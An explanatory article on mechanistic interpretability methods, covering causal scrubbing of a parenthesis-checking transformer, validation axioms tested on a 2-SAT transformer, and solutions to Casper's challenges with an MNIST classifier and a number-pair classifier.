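4. Run the tree on all these strings and compute the loss against the reference string's label. Repeat, and average.

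In the simplest hypothesis that Chan and colleagues tested, heads 1.0 and 2.0 report only whether the counts are equal, head 2.1 reports the horizon test, and no other direct contribution to the output matters. Suppose the reference is `(())()`, which passes both tests. One trial might look like this:

| Part of the network | What its string must share with the reference | Possible string |
|---|---|---|
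| Head 1.0 | equal counts | `)(()` |
| Head 2.0 | equal counts | `()()` |
| Head 2.1 | passing the horizon test | `()))` |
| Everything else that feeds the output | nothing | `((()` |

The network never receives the reference string, and three of the four strings it does receive are unbalanced. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "balanced".

Unlike causal tracing, scrubbing starts from a finished explanation and randomises everything the explanation does not constrain, so it tests claims about what a component represents as well as where the information passes. Researchers must first find the explanation by other means.

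The replacement values always come from real inputs and are never zeros or averages. Chan and colleagues justify this with a hypothetical network in which a backup module, M3, takes over whenever module M2 outputs zero. Replacing M2's output with zeros activates M3, so M2 appears to do nothing. Using M2's output from another string instead doesn't activate M3, and performance drops as it should.

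### From a simple account to a detailed one

To put losses on a common scale, Chan and colleagues define

share of loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

where the shuffled loss is what the network scores when its answers are paired with the labels of random other strings. That loss is 4.30, so a hypothesis with a scrubbed loss of 4.30 recovers 0% and one with a loss of 0.0003 recovers 100%. Each score rests on 2,000 scrubbed trials.

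The simple hypothesis in the table recovered 88%. Its errors fell mostly on balanced strings, where the loss averaged 1.31, compared with 0.25 on unbalanced ones. A possible reason is that, under the hypothesis, a string like `)(()` in the table can replace a balanced one because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 respond to its first parenthesis with evidence that the string is unbalanced.

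Adding the first-parenthesis test to the hypothesis for these two heads raised the score to 93% and halved the loss on balanced strings, to 0.65. The new hypothesis also allows the heads to receive a string like `)(()` when the reference has unequal counts, a swap the old one ruled out. If those strings had carried weaker evidence of imbalance, the loss on unbalanced strings would have risen, but it fell slightly, to 0.18.

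Chan and colleagues then specified that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0's output at position 1 and from the identity of the first parenthesis. They randomised everything else upstream of the two heads, and the score fell to 88%. When they also randomised head 0.0's output on these paths as a control, the score was 84%. The difference is statistically significant, but the information supposedly central to the count test adds only four points to the score. Part of the reason must be that head 2.1 still catches most unbalanced strings by itself, since only one in eight of all possible strings of 40 parentheses passes the horizon test.

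A related experiment tested how head 0.0 encodes the proportion. If a(open) and a(close) are the average vectors it writes for the two kinds of parenthesis, its output should be close to a fixed vector plus

φ(p) = (2p − 1) · [a(open) − a(close)] / 2

The researchers split the real output into φ(p) and a remainder, then swapped the remainder freely between strings. The score stayed at 88%, so the encoding appears right, at least for the count test.

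Head 2.1 was harder to explain. Under the hypothesis, its input at each position carries only the horizon result for that position, so each position can receive its activation from a different string. This resampling recovered 77%, and the loss on balanced strings rose sharply to 3.61. The test is strict because a trace of imbalance at a single position can change the model's classification of the whole string. If each draw had a 2% chance of containing such a trace, 40 independent draws would include at least one 55% of the time.

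Some of those traces came from a simplification. Head 0.0 also pays a little attention to positions before its own, so Chan and colleagues replaced p(i) with a weighted average:

adjusted p(i) = b · p(before i) + (1 − b) · p(i)

Here p(before i) is the proportion of open parentheses to the left of position i, and b is the total attention on those positions, which depends on i and the string's length. The change brought the score to 84% and leaves the algorithm correct. In a string with equal numbers of open and close parentheses, the proportions of open parentheses before and after any cut average to one half when weighted by length. Since b always gives the left part less weight than its length would, the adjusted proportion exceeds one half exactly when p(i) does. The change may alter the result of this comparison for strings with unequal counts, but those strings fail the count test anyway.

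Chan and colleagues rejected one apparent improvement. Starting from the 77% version, they split the input to head 2.1 at each position into four terms and drew each term from a separate string. This hypothesis is more specific, so it should have scored the same or lower, but it recovered 84% because mixing terms from several strings diluted the stray evidence of imbalance. The hypothesis also allows all four terms to come from one string, which would bring the score back to 77%. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary require such joint draws, so that a hypothesis would be judged by the least favourable sampling it permits.

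The most detailed account combined the φ encoding with the adjusted horizon test. It recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22, almost exactly the sum of the losses from the two halves (0.53 and 0.68). There is some evidence that the account omits a mechanism in which head 1.1 may detect certain horizon failures and pass that information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. This would also explain why head 2.0 flagged strings it should have passed.

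### Worse than a constant guess

The 72% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the zero point of the scale is very low. A shuffled network is as confident as before, but about 39% of its answers are wrong. For the average loss to reach 4.30, the loss on each wrong answer must be about 11, which means the network gives the right answer a probability of less than 1 in 50,000.

Now take a "classifier" that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of balanced strings in the data. Its loss is

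−(0.26 · ln 0.26 + 0.74 · ln 0.74) = 0.573

which amounts to 87% of the loss recovered. The last column of this table rescales the published losses so that the constant guess scores 0%.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered, shuffled labels as zero | Recovered, constant guess as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal count and horizon | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| First-parenthesis test added | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
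| Inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 specified | 0.55 | 87% | 88% | 4% |
| The same, with φ encoding | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| Head 2.1 by position | 0.97 | 85% | 77% | −69% |
| The same, with adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Most detailed account | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |

Only the version with the first-parenthesis test clearly beats the constant guess. Three others beat it by about one standard error, and all the versions that specify how head 2.1 gets its information do worse.

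The researchers conceded this in a comment on the online version of their work and said they probably should have included the comparison. They still consider the explanation meaningful. Scrubbing feeds the network real activations, so its answers remain as extreme as before, and wrong answers produce a large loss. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's output to suit its new error rate would bring its loss well below that of a constant guess. According to another comment, nobody else should be expected to care about results that are worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

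The accuracies support the researchers' reply. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time, and even the most detailed account is right only 82% of the time. If we keep each of that account's answers but replace its stated confidence with a flat 82%, the loss is 0.47, below the 0.573 of the constant guess. The detailed account therefore captures part of what the network computes, but far less than one might assume from the 72% figure. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

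### How a wrong feature can pass

The equal-count hypothesis was wrong about heads 1.0 and 2.0, but its score of 88% did not reveal the error. Chan and colleagues noticed it only because earlier work had pointed to the first parenthesis. A swap lowers the score only when it brings in a string on which the hypothesised feature and the true one disagree, and such strings can be rare. In a dataset of random strings of 40 parentheses, with balanced strings added until they make up 26% of the total, the equal-count test and its stricter version would disagree on only about 5% of strings.

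The horizon and count tests also overlap heavily. About three-quarters of unbalanced strings in such a dataset fail both, so a head that performs one test often appears to perform the other. Other researchers have trained parenthesis classifiers on data that leaves the intended rule ambiguous, to see which rule each network learns. To find the strings responsible for the harm, Chan and colleagues recommend running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed.

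Hypotheses can also pass for reasons unrelated to correlation. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Thibodeau and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on small hand-built programs whose workings they knew. It did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, giving higher losses to the more wrong of 24 hypotheses about the order.

Causal scrubbing failed to reject a false hypothesis about a program meant to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The program returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and randomises the first, which makes the output random but still right half the time. The loss falls on some inputs and rises on others, leaving the average unchanged, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

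Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation and advise looking at the loss on individual inputs. Cancellation is more likely when the original model performs badly, since a scrubbed model can only improve on inputs that the original gets wrong. The parenthesis checker rarely errs, so there is little risk of cancellation against its original loss. But the diluted evidence in head 2.1's input shows that a flawed hypothesis can still score better when one error in the scrubbed network offsets another.

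Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two procedures that give the same results on the test inputs. A hypothesis that part of a network sorts a list will pass whichever sorting algorithm that part uses. The procedures may give different results on inputs outside the test set, which matters for predicting how the network will behave there.

A reply to Scheurer and colleagues proposes a modest reading of scrubbing, as a way to compute one aggressive prediction of a hypothesis. False hypotheses sometimes make true predictions, so passing proves little by itself, and a clear failure is stronger evidence against a hypothesis than a pass is for it. For the parenthesis checker, the evidence against the detailed account of head 2.1 as a complete explanation is therefore firmer than the evidence for the simple account that scored 93%. Researchers have since applied scrubbing to other networks,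 including an image classifier, and the same asymmetry applies there.

### A 2-SAT classifier and its axioms

Causal scrubbing evaluates an explanation by the network's output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) argue that this doesn't directly confirm that the network's intermediate values match the steps of the explanation. They worked out what a fuller test would require and tried it on a transformer that solves 2-SAT, a logic problem.

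A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins two variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. For example, "(a or b) and (b or not c)" is satisfiable because setting b to true satisfies both clauses. If we add "(not b or not b)", the formula is still satisfiable, with a true, b false and c false. If we also add "(not a or b)", no assignment works.

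Palumbo and colleagues used formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. Their network has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second, and it classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. The algorithm they recovered has two stages:

1. The first layer parses the formula. In each clause, the token for the second variable attends mostly to itself and to the first variable, so its vector comes to represent the whole clause.
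2. The second layer tries out assignments. Five variables have 32 possible assignments. Of the 512 hidden neurons in this layer's MLP, only 34 have a real effect on the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Each fires when certain assignments satisfy the formula, and one active neuron is enough to settle the answer, so the final step is in effect a logical OR.

The network thus learned brute force, even though faster methods for 2-SAT exist. With 32 assignments to try, it could afford to.

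To compare an explanation with a network, an experimenter needs to translate between them. One function reads activations as symbols, for example "this vector represents the clause (a or b)", and another turns symbols back into activations. Four axioms then state what should hold on nearly all inputs:

- Prefix equivalence: run the network up to some step and read off the symbols. They should match what the explanation computes from the original input.
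- Component equivalence: read off the symbols just before a step and apply that one step of the explanation. The result should match the symbols in the network just after it.
- Prefix replaceability: replace everything in the network up to some step with the explanation's version. The final answer should stay the same.
- Component replaceability: replace only one step. The final answer should again stay the same.

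The prefix versions are included because small errors can accumulate, so an explanation that is nearly right at every step may still differ greatly from the network by the last one. Palumbo and colleagues consider all four axioms necessary, but perhaps not sufficient in every case. For each axiom, they measure the share of inputs that violate it and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

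In the parsing stage, the clauses read from the network matched the formula in every test case, ignoring the order of the two variables within a clause. Replacing the first layer's output with standard vectors for those clauses changed at most 4.2% of the answers.

They compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron fires if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less likely to fire.

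| Violations | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Firing pattern of the neurons differs | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer changes after replacement | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple lists explain the final answer better, but they are clearly worse at describing what the neurons do. This happens because the OR at the end gives the same answer no matter which neuron fires, as long as one does. An experimenter who looked only at outputs would have unknowingly kept the less accurate description.

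The 18.2% makes the errors look worse than they are, because a formula counts as a violation if even one of the 34 neurons differs. If their errors were independent, each neuron would be wrong on only about 0.6% of formulas. A more serious weakness is that the low rates of changed answers depend on a boost. The researchers count a neuron as firing above an activation of 0.5, but they set every firing neuron to 2 when they put the explanation's version into the network. Without this boost, replacement changed up to 24.9% of the answers with decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists. How strongly the neurons fire evidently affects the answers, and neither description covers it.

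Palumbo and colleagues state two further axioms only informally and did not test them. Both require that the explanation can be compiled back into a neural network. The weaker axiom requires the compiled network to have the same architecture as the original, and the stronger also requires the same weights.

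## An image classifier with a hidden labelling rule

The researchers who explained the parenthesis checker and the 2-SAT solver chose their own tasks and knew the labelling rules in advance. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, thought too much interpretability research worked this way, testing tools on simple problems picked because the tools were likely to succeed. In February 2023, Casper therefore set two challenges using networks the contestants had not chosen.

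For each challenge, Casper invented a labelling rule, kept it secret and trained a small network on the resulting labels. Contestants received the network and had to recover the rule as a short program and explain mechanistically how the network computes its answer. One network sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes. The other, a one-layer transformer, does the same for pairs of whole numbers. They follow their rules on 95.58% and 97.27% of test inputs, respectively. Casper meant these errors to be part of the difficulty, since networks in practical use rarely learn a neat rule exactly.

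The digits come from MNIST, a public collection of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The classes are called 0 and 1, but these labels don't refer to the digits in the images. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduce it to 400 numbers. These feed a layer of 200 neurons, which feeds the two class scores. Casper also hinted that the rule fits in one sentence and that a particular image of a handwritten 1 might help.

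Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out the rule during a hackathon. Heimersheim, writing as StefanHex (2023), published the solution in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*.

### Two arms and a corner

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with the 200 neurons, because each class score is a weighted sum of their activations. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Two directions accounted for about 90% of the variation. Plotted along them, the images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 spread along both arms. Class 1 therefore seemed to contain two kinds of image.

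Feature visualisation searches for an input that makes a chosen neuron or direction respond as strongly as possible. Visualising the arms did not show clearly what they represented. Visualising the neurons one at a time worked better, because some produced a bright 1 and others a dark 1 on a bright background. Each arm depended mostly on neurons of one kind.

Casper's clue image lay at the far end of one arm. The image furthest along the other arm was a handwritten 0, which did not help. They then tried the clue with black and white swapped, which they call the "anti-1", and it matched the second arm's direction. By their final count, 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect the anti-1 and 121 are dead, meaning they do nothing useful. All the neurons that matter push towards class 1, so class 0 appears to be the default answer when neither group responds strongly.

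### From templates to a formula

After some trial and error, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expressed the rule as a single score. If x(i) is the brightness of pixel i in the image, from 0 to 255, and c(i) is the brightness of the same pixel in the clue, from 0 to 1, then

s = Σ x(i) · [c(i) − ½]

An image belongs to class 0 if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise. About 29,000 images fall inside this band, 17,000 fall above it (like the 1), and 14,000 fall below it (like the anti-1).

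If we treat the clue as pure black and white, every pixel on its stroke counts +½ and every other pixel −½, so s is half the difference between the "ink" on the stroke and the ink elsewhere. Class 0 contains the images with about 61 to 136 more fully white pixels off the stroke than on it. An image can count as close to the 1 just by having very little ink. Even a blank image would, since its score is 0. Testing the network on a blank image would be an easy way to check whether it follows the rule beyond ordinary digits.

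Casper had written the rule differently. According to Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the label is 1 if the image's L1 distance from the clue is small or large, and 0 if it is in between. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. For a black-and-white clue,

Σ |x(i) − 255·c(i)| = 255 · Σ c(i) − 2s

The first term on the right is the same for every image, so a band of distances corresponds to a band of scores. Real MNIST digits have grey edges, so the match is slightly inexact.

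The formula agrees with the network on 96.2% of images. This is about as high as could be expected, because even Casper's exact rule would match the network only when the network is right. For the same reason, the agreement rate could not distinguish the true rule from a close approximation. Casper confirmed the rule before the solution was published, but not the account of the neurons. Casper had written the labels but not the mechanism, so that account has no known answer to check it against.

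### Why zero was the wrong baseline

The obvious test of that account is to ablate each group of detectors and see which images change class. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first set the activations to zero, expecting zero to mean "nothing detected". But zeroing the anti-1 detectors pushed almost every image into class 1.

This happens because these detectors lower the logit difference when they detect nothing. Setting them to zero removes this negative contribution, so the network's score for class 1 rises even on images unrelated to the anti-1.

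To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the logit difference D (class 1 minus class 0) equals the sum of the two groups' contributions plus 1. The anti-1 group contributes −3 at rest and +1 when it detects its pattern.

| Image | 1 detectors | Anti-1 detectors | D, intact | D, anti-1 group at zero | D, anti-1 group at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the 1 | 4 | −3 | +2 | +5 | +2 |
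| Like the anti-1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | −3 | −2 | +1 | −2 |

Zero ablation gives the opposite of the correct result. Images that need the anti-1 detectors keep their label, while images that resemble neither template change theirs. An experimenter who trusted this result would wrongly conclude that the detectors matter only for images that contain nothing for them to detect.

Holding a neuron at a constant value has the same effect as deleting it and adjusting the fixed terms (biases) that the next layer adds to its sums, as *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out. Here the next layer computes the class scores, so changing the constant shifts D by the same amount for every image. In the table, the zero column is always 3 above the minimum column. The failed experiment had therefore both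 removed the detectors' information and moved the decision threshold.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn solved this by setting each neuron to its lowest value in the dataset, which they had found to be its resting level. Mean ablation would also have worked in the invented example. With the real proportions of images, the anti-1 group's mean contribution is −2.07, close enough to its resting value of −3 to give the same classes.

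The published list of layers does not fit this account. It puts a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between the 200 neurons and the class scores. If activations can't be negative and every neuron that matters pushes towards class 1, setting them to zero can only lower D. Intervening before the ReLU wouldn't explain the failure either, because raising a negative value to zero there leaves the output unchanged. The reported results make sense if the activations feeding the scores can be negative, so either the list of layers or the description of the neurons is probably inaccurate. The notebook that accompanies the solution should show which.

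No fixed ablation value is neutral in every network. Zero is arbitrary for the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, but the mean is not reliably better. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In the 2018 experiments on cumulative ablation, the mean was sometimes preferable in the first layer of networks trained on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, while zero was usually preferable in the second. Less damage doesn't prove that a baseline is neutral, since a badly chosen constant can happen to favour the right answers.

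The same difficulty arises when an experimenter blanks out part of an image instead of a neuron. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that a grey or black patch can carry information for a network even though it looks empty to a person, and that what counts as empty depends on the network's training.

The dataset minimum suits detectors whose activation is normally at its lowest and rises when they detect something. It would be a poor choice for a neuron that signals by lowering its activation. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if the concept's presence lowers its activation, and shows that image classifiers use such neurons. For example, a classifier may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout. Setting such a neuron to its minimum would affect the rest of the network as if the snout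 were present.

### Removing one group at a time

With the minimum as baseline, the ablations matched the predictions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn divided the images into those more similar to the 1 and those more similar to the anti-1. Removing the 48 detectors of the 1 cut accuracy to about 50% on the first set and barely changed it on the second. Removing the 31 anti-1 detectors had the opposite effect, and removing both groups reduced accuracy to chance on both sets.

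Each set contains many images from the middle of the band, which belong to class 0, and about half of all images are in that class. If ablation makes the network answer "class 0" to every image in a set, it will be right about half the time. An accuracy of 50% therefore probably doesn't mean that the network was guessing. Answering "class 0" every time would also fit the finding that ablating either group lowers the logit difference.

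Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had grouped the neurons by the arm of the V on which they respond, so the neurons that detect the 1 are already near their minimum on anti-1 images, and setting them to that minimum could hardly change anything there. The drop on each group's own images is more informative, because it shows that the remaining neurons in the layer can't supply the evidence that either group provided.

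Ablation is also easier to interpret at this layer than in the middle of a network. Each class score adds up the neurons' contributions, so the neurons don't interact in the way that made the OR and AND networks look different under noising and denoising. An experimenter could calculate the effect of every ablation on D from the stored activations and the final weights.

### Swapping activations between images

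For a stricter test, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used causal scrubbing, which avoids the search for a neutral constant. They made all of the following swaps at once:

- A dead neuron received its activation from any random image.
- A detector of the 1 received its activation from any other image outside the 1-like region, if the current image was also outside it. For an image inside the region, the donor had to have a similar score s.
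- An anti-1 detector followed the same procedure with the anti-1-like region.

The threshold for "similar" was a free choice, so they tried tolerances from 0.01% to 10%. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same at tolerances up to about 1%, and the share fell below 93% only at larger tolerances. Casper considered this the most compelling evidence in the solution.

As with the parenthesis checker, such a percentage needs to be compared with that of a constant answer. Always answering "class 1" would match the formula's labels on about 52% of images, and the network's labels at a similar rate. The scrubbed network does far better, closing 85% to 88% of the gap between 52% and full agreement. This measure is also less strict than the loss used for the parenthesis checker, because it ignores the network's confidence.

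Heimersheim and Hobbhahn attribute the missing 6% or so to behaviour that their hypothesis doesn't cover. Much of it may come from the boundaries of the band, even if the neurons are divided correctly. The formula and the network disagree on 3.8% of images. When such an image is under test, the formula permits the wrong swaps, and when it is a donor, it passes on an unexpected activation. Together these effects could produce a loss of about the observed size.

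The test supports the claim that the 200 neurons respond to the score s and that the network's answer depends on whether either group is active. It does not show how the convolutional layers, which the interventions did not change, compute anything like s from the pixels. A full explanation of the network would also need to cover that step.

Casper's labelling rule also made this an unusually favourable image task, because the rule needs only one template and its inverse. By contrast, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that, as far as its researchers knew, nobody had a mechanistic account of how even very simple networks with a hidden layer recognise the ten MNIST digits. The researchers tried several algorithms for dictionary learning, which represents activations as combinations of a few features, on a range of small digit classifiers. The resulting features looked like templates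 for different ways of drawing each digit, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these were the networks' real units of computation or just clusters of similar images.

### What the clue contributed

The V-shape, the feature visualisations and the clue image helped produce the hypothesis but could not establish it. Feature visualisation is particularly easy to overinterpret. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks process natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process the synthetic images generated by feature visualisation very differently from natural ones.

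Visualising a neuron by maximising its activation has another limitation, which doesn't show up on MNIST. Hesse and colleagues explain that if a neuron encodes an absence, the image that excites it most leaves out whatever suppresses it. In a photograph, that absence may not be visible. In a digit image, an absence of ink is a black area, so the missing stroke appeared as a dark 1, which gave Heimersheim and Hobbhahn the idea of the anti-1.

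Heimersheim and Hobbhahn submitted an early version of the solution at the end of the hackathon, and Heimersheim added the interventions and the scrubbing test afterwards. Those later experiments are the main evidence for the mechanism. Finding the rule is weaker evidence that looking inside a network is useful, because the clue revealed so much about it. Casper came to regret including the clue because one person used it to find the rule by trying inputs on the network, without any mechanistic analysis. Casper remained confident, though, that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

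## Two explanations of one number-pair classifier

Casper's second network labels pairs of whole numbers, and the two published explanations of it conflict. The network receives a number x, a number y and a third token that never changes. Both numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network is a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 hidden neurons, and it outputs its label, 0 or 1, at the third token. Casper trained it on half of the pairs, and it labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

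### The rule behind the labels

After the contest, Casper published the labelling rule as a short program. It starts with a number z that depends only on x:

z = (whole part of x^1.5) mod 8 − 5

where "mod 8" means the remainder after division by 8. Three adjustments follow:

- If x² < 200√y, add 3.
- If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
- If z is now below −3 and y < 133 − x, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if z ends up negative, and 1 otherwise.

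The labels form a grid with a row for each x and a column for each y. In row 40, for example, 40^1.5 is about 252.98, and 252 leaves a remainder of 4, so z starts at −1. The first inequality holds from y = 65 onwards and raises z to 2. For smaller y, z is −3 or −1, so the row has label 0 up to column 64 and label 1 from column 65.

Under the program, 43 rows have the same label throughout, 50 change label once and 20 change twice. Always answering 0 would be right for 57% of pairs. A table that ignored y and gave each row its more common label would be right for 85%, so a classifier can score high on this task even if it handles y poorly.

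### Two filters and an AND

Heimersheim, again writing as StefanHex, published the first explanation in May 2023. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had reached the basic solution in about 24 working hours, without knowing the rule.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started with attention. The third token is always the same, so all information about x and y at that position has to arrive through the attention heads. The weight each head gives each token varies from pair to pair. When they replaced these weights with their averages over all pairs, the network still gave its original answer for 92.9% of pairs. They concluded that the variation was mostly noise and analysed the simplified network.

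With the weights fixed, the vector at the third token after attention is a constant plus one vector that depends on x and another that depends on y. Principal component analysis showed that two directions in this space separate the classes well. Apart from constants, the values along them are

α(x, y) = a₁(x) + a₂(y)

β(x, y) = b₁(x) + b₂(y)

The researchers call these two sums filters. The network outputs 1 when both exceed their thresholds, and the MLP implements this AND approximately. If the filters are computed from the inputs with fixed attention, their AND matches the fixed-attention network on 97.9% of pairs but the full network on only 91.5%. Boundaries drawn through the full network's activations match its output on 97.4% of pairs.

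They then tested the explanation with causal scrubbing. They swapped in random values for the other 126 directions, and swapped the values of α and β between pairs on the same side of the threshold. When one filter was below its threshold, they also let the other take any value, because an AND is false if either input is false. With all these swaps at once, the score was 94.1%. The write-up describes this both as accuracy against the true labels, with a ceiling of 98.6%, and as agreement with the unaltered network. Agreement seems more likely, since a version of the test that left three directions alone scored 99.3%, which is above that ceiling.

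The scrubbing swapped real activations only after attention had finished, so those activations already included any effect of the varying attention weights. The scrubbing therefore supports the AND but cannot show whether attention matters.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in the grid rather than learning the rule. It had compressed most of the labels into four lists of 114 numbers, with one number per token in each list. They argued that this made the original program impractical to recover from the weights. The network can still classify unseen pairs correctly, because a value learned for x = 40 from about 56 training pairs also applies to the rest of row 40.

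### Rows painted by neurons

Rick Goldstein, who posts as RGRGRG, spent 24 days on the same network and argued in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (July 2023) that it does contain a coherent algorithm. By then Casper had released the rule, and Goldstein drew its three curves over the plots of each neuron's activity.

The proposed algorithm works on one row at a time. Each x determines the row's pattern and the columns where the label changes, and y determines which side of those cutoffs a pair falls on. Row 16, for example, has label 1 only from column 2 to column 48. Goldstein found neurons in the MLP that seem to paint parts of rows in this way, and picked four as representatives:

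- Neuron 78 pushes whole rows towards label 1.
- Neuron 632 pushes the right-hand part of certain rows towards 1.
- Neuron 397 pushes the left-hand part of certain rows towards 0.
- Neuron 877 pushes the right-hand part of certain rows towards 0.

In this account, the network can produce a row like row 16 by pushing the whole row towards 1 and then outweighing that push at both ends. The sum of these four contributions reproduced the full network's answer for 98.7% of pairs when Goldstein set the other 1,020 neurons, and everything else that feeds the class scores, to zero.

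That is a striking result for four neurons, but Goldstein chose them deliberately, and a layer of 1,024 neurons contains about 45 billion sets of four. The result also shows only that the four are sufficient. Goldstein sorted all the neurons with a sizeable effect into five families, the fifth of which is small and pushes the left-hand part towards 1. Many neurons within a family look alike, so removing the chosen four from the full network might change little. The four alone also do badly on rows whose label changes twice.

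The resemblance to the rule's curves is weaker evidence than it looks. Any set of neurons that reproduces 98.7% of an accurate network's answers must collectively trace most of the rule's boundaries, whatever algorithm produced those answers.

Goldstein's second claim concerned attention. Judging by the weights that handle position, seven of the eight heads favour x over y, and head 2 is the exception. Goldstein repeated the averaging experiment while leaving some heads free to vary:

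| Heads left free to vary | Same answer as the full network |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
| Head 4 | 95.4% |
| Any one of the other six | 92.9% to 93.3% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Fixing every head lowers accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, and freeing heads 2 and 4 restores 6.0 of those points. Goldstein's working hypothesis is that these heads, mostly head 2, carry a noisy value of y to the third token. Probes at that token recovered x perfectly but y only 78% of the time, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

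### What the accounts disagree about

| Question | Heimersheim and Hobbhahn | Goldstein |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the label? | Two filters joined by AND | Neurons that paint parts of rows |
| Does varying attention matter? | Barely, and probably as noise | Yes, because head 2 carries y |
| What did the network learn? | Memorised shapes | An algorithm with imprecise cutoffs |

On the first question, the two accounts largely describe the same computation at different levels. Within a row, x is constant, so α passes its threshold exactly when a₂(y) exceeds a value specific to that row. If a₂ rises steadily with y, every column to the right of a cutoff passes. A filter whose function of y falls steadily passes the columns to the left of its cutoff instead. Joining the two filters with AND produces a row like row 16. Goldstein's neurons use similar sums, since with fixed attention each neuron's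 input is also a function of x plus a function of y.

The match is incomplete because two steady filters joined by AND cannot produce a row that goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, as nine of the 113 rows do. Either the filters are uneven enough to handle those rows, or other parts of the network handle them.

The disagreement over attention is real, though both sides accept that the heads carry x and y to the third token. The dispute is over what the network gains when the weights change from pair to pair. Because the third token is constant, a head's score for x depends only on x and its score for y only on y. If these scores are s(x) and t(y), the weight on y is

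weight on y = exp(t(y)) / [exp(s(x)) + exp(t(y)) + constant]

The share of y's vector in the mixture therefore depends on both numbers. Averaging the weights removes this dependence and leaves a plain sum.

Goldstein's figures count against the claim that the variation barely matters. A table that ignored y would already score about 85%, so roughly 15 points depend on y, and fixing attention loses nearly half of them. (The comparison is rough, because the 85% measures agreement with the rule and the 7.1 points measure agreement with the network.)

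However, the figures do not show that head 2 carries y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suggest that the network may have adapted to attention weights that happen to vary. If so, holding those weights constant would also do damage. They predicted that the fixed-attention network's errors would lie near the filters' thresholds, and their plot agrees, but a noisy copy of y would cause errors in the same places.

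The third disagreement, over whether the network learned an algorithm, is partly about wording. In a later comment, Goldstein suggested that the network might have a coherent method for colouring rows and still find the cutoffs by interpolating between nearby training examples.

The network's errors fit that suggestion. Casper asked why they occur only near the curved boundaries, when the irregular horizontal bars come out so well. The bars are easy because each x has its own learned vector, which can store any pattern for its row. The exact column where the label changes is harder to learn, since half the columns in each row are missing from the training data. Suppose a simple interpolator were given each row's pattern and placed each change of label midway between the nearest training examples on either side. It would be wrong by two-thirds of a column on average, or about 60 pairs over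 the 90 changes in the grid. The network gets about 180 pairs wrong, whereas one that had learned the formulas exactly would make no errors.

### Checks that leave the question open

Goldstein acknowledged not having validated the mechanism independently. The main check was to build a transformer by hand that works in the proposed way, as described in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023). For row 40, this network stores 64.5 and computes y − 64.5, which is negative up to column 64 and positive from column 65. It has two attention heads, one to copy x and one to copy y, and 26 neurons in its MLP. It reproduces the rule on every pair.

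This proves that a transformer can implement the algorithm, but it doesn't show that Casper's network does. Goldstein also had to add a distinction missing from the original hypothesis to get every pair right. After that, a linear probe at the third token, just after attention, predicted 75.5% of the hand-built network's answers and 85.2% of the trained network's. Reversing some of the subtractions in the hand-built network raised its figure to 84.0%. These results left Goldstein slightly less confident in the hypothesis.

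Goldstein was also surprised that the probe did so poorly on the trained network, given how clearly principal component analysis separates its classes. This is probably because a linear probe draws only one straight boundary, and an AND of two filters needs two.

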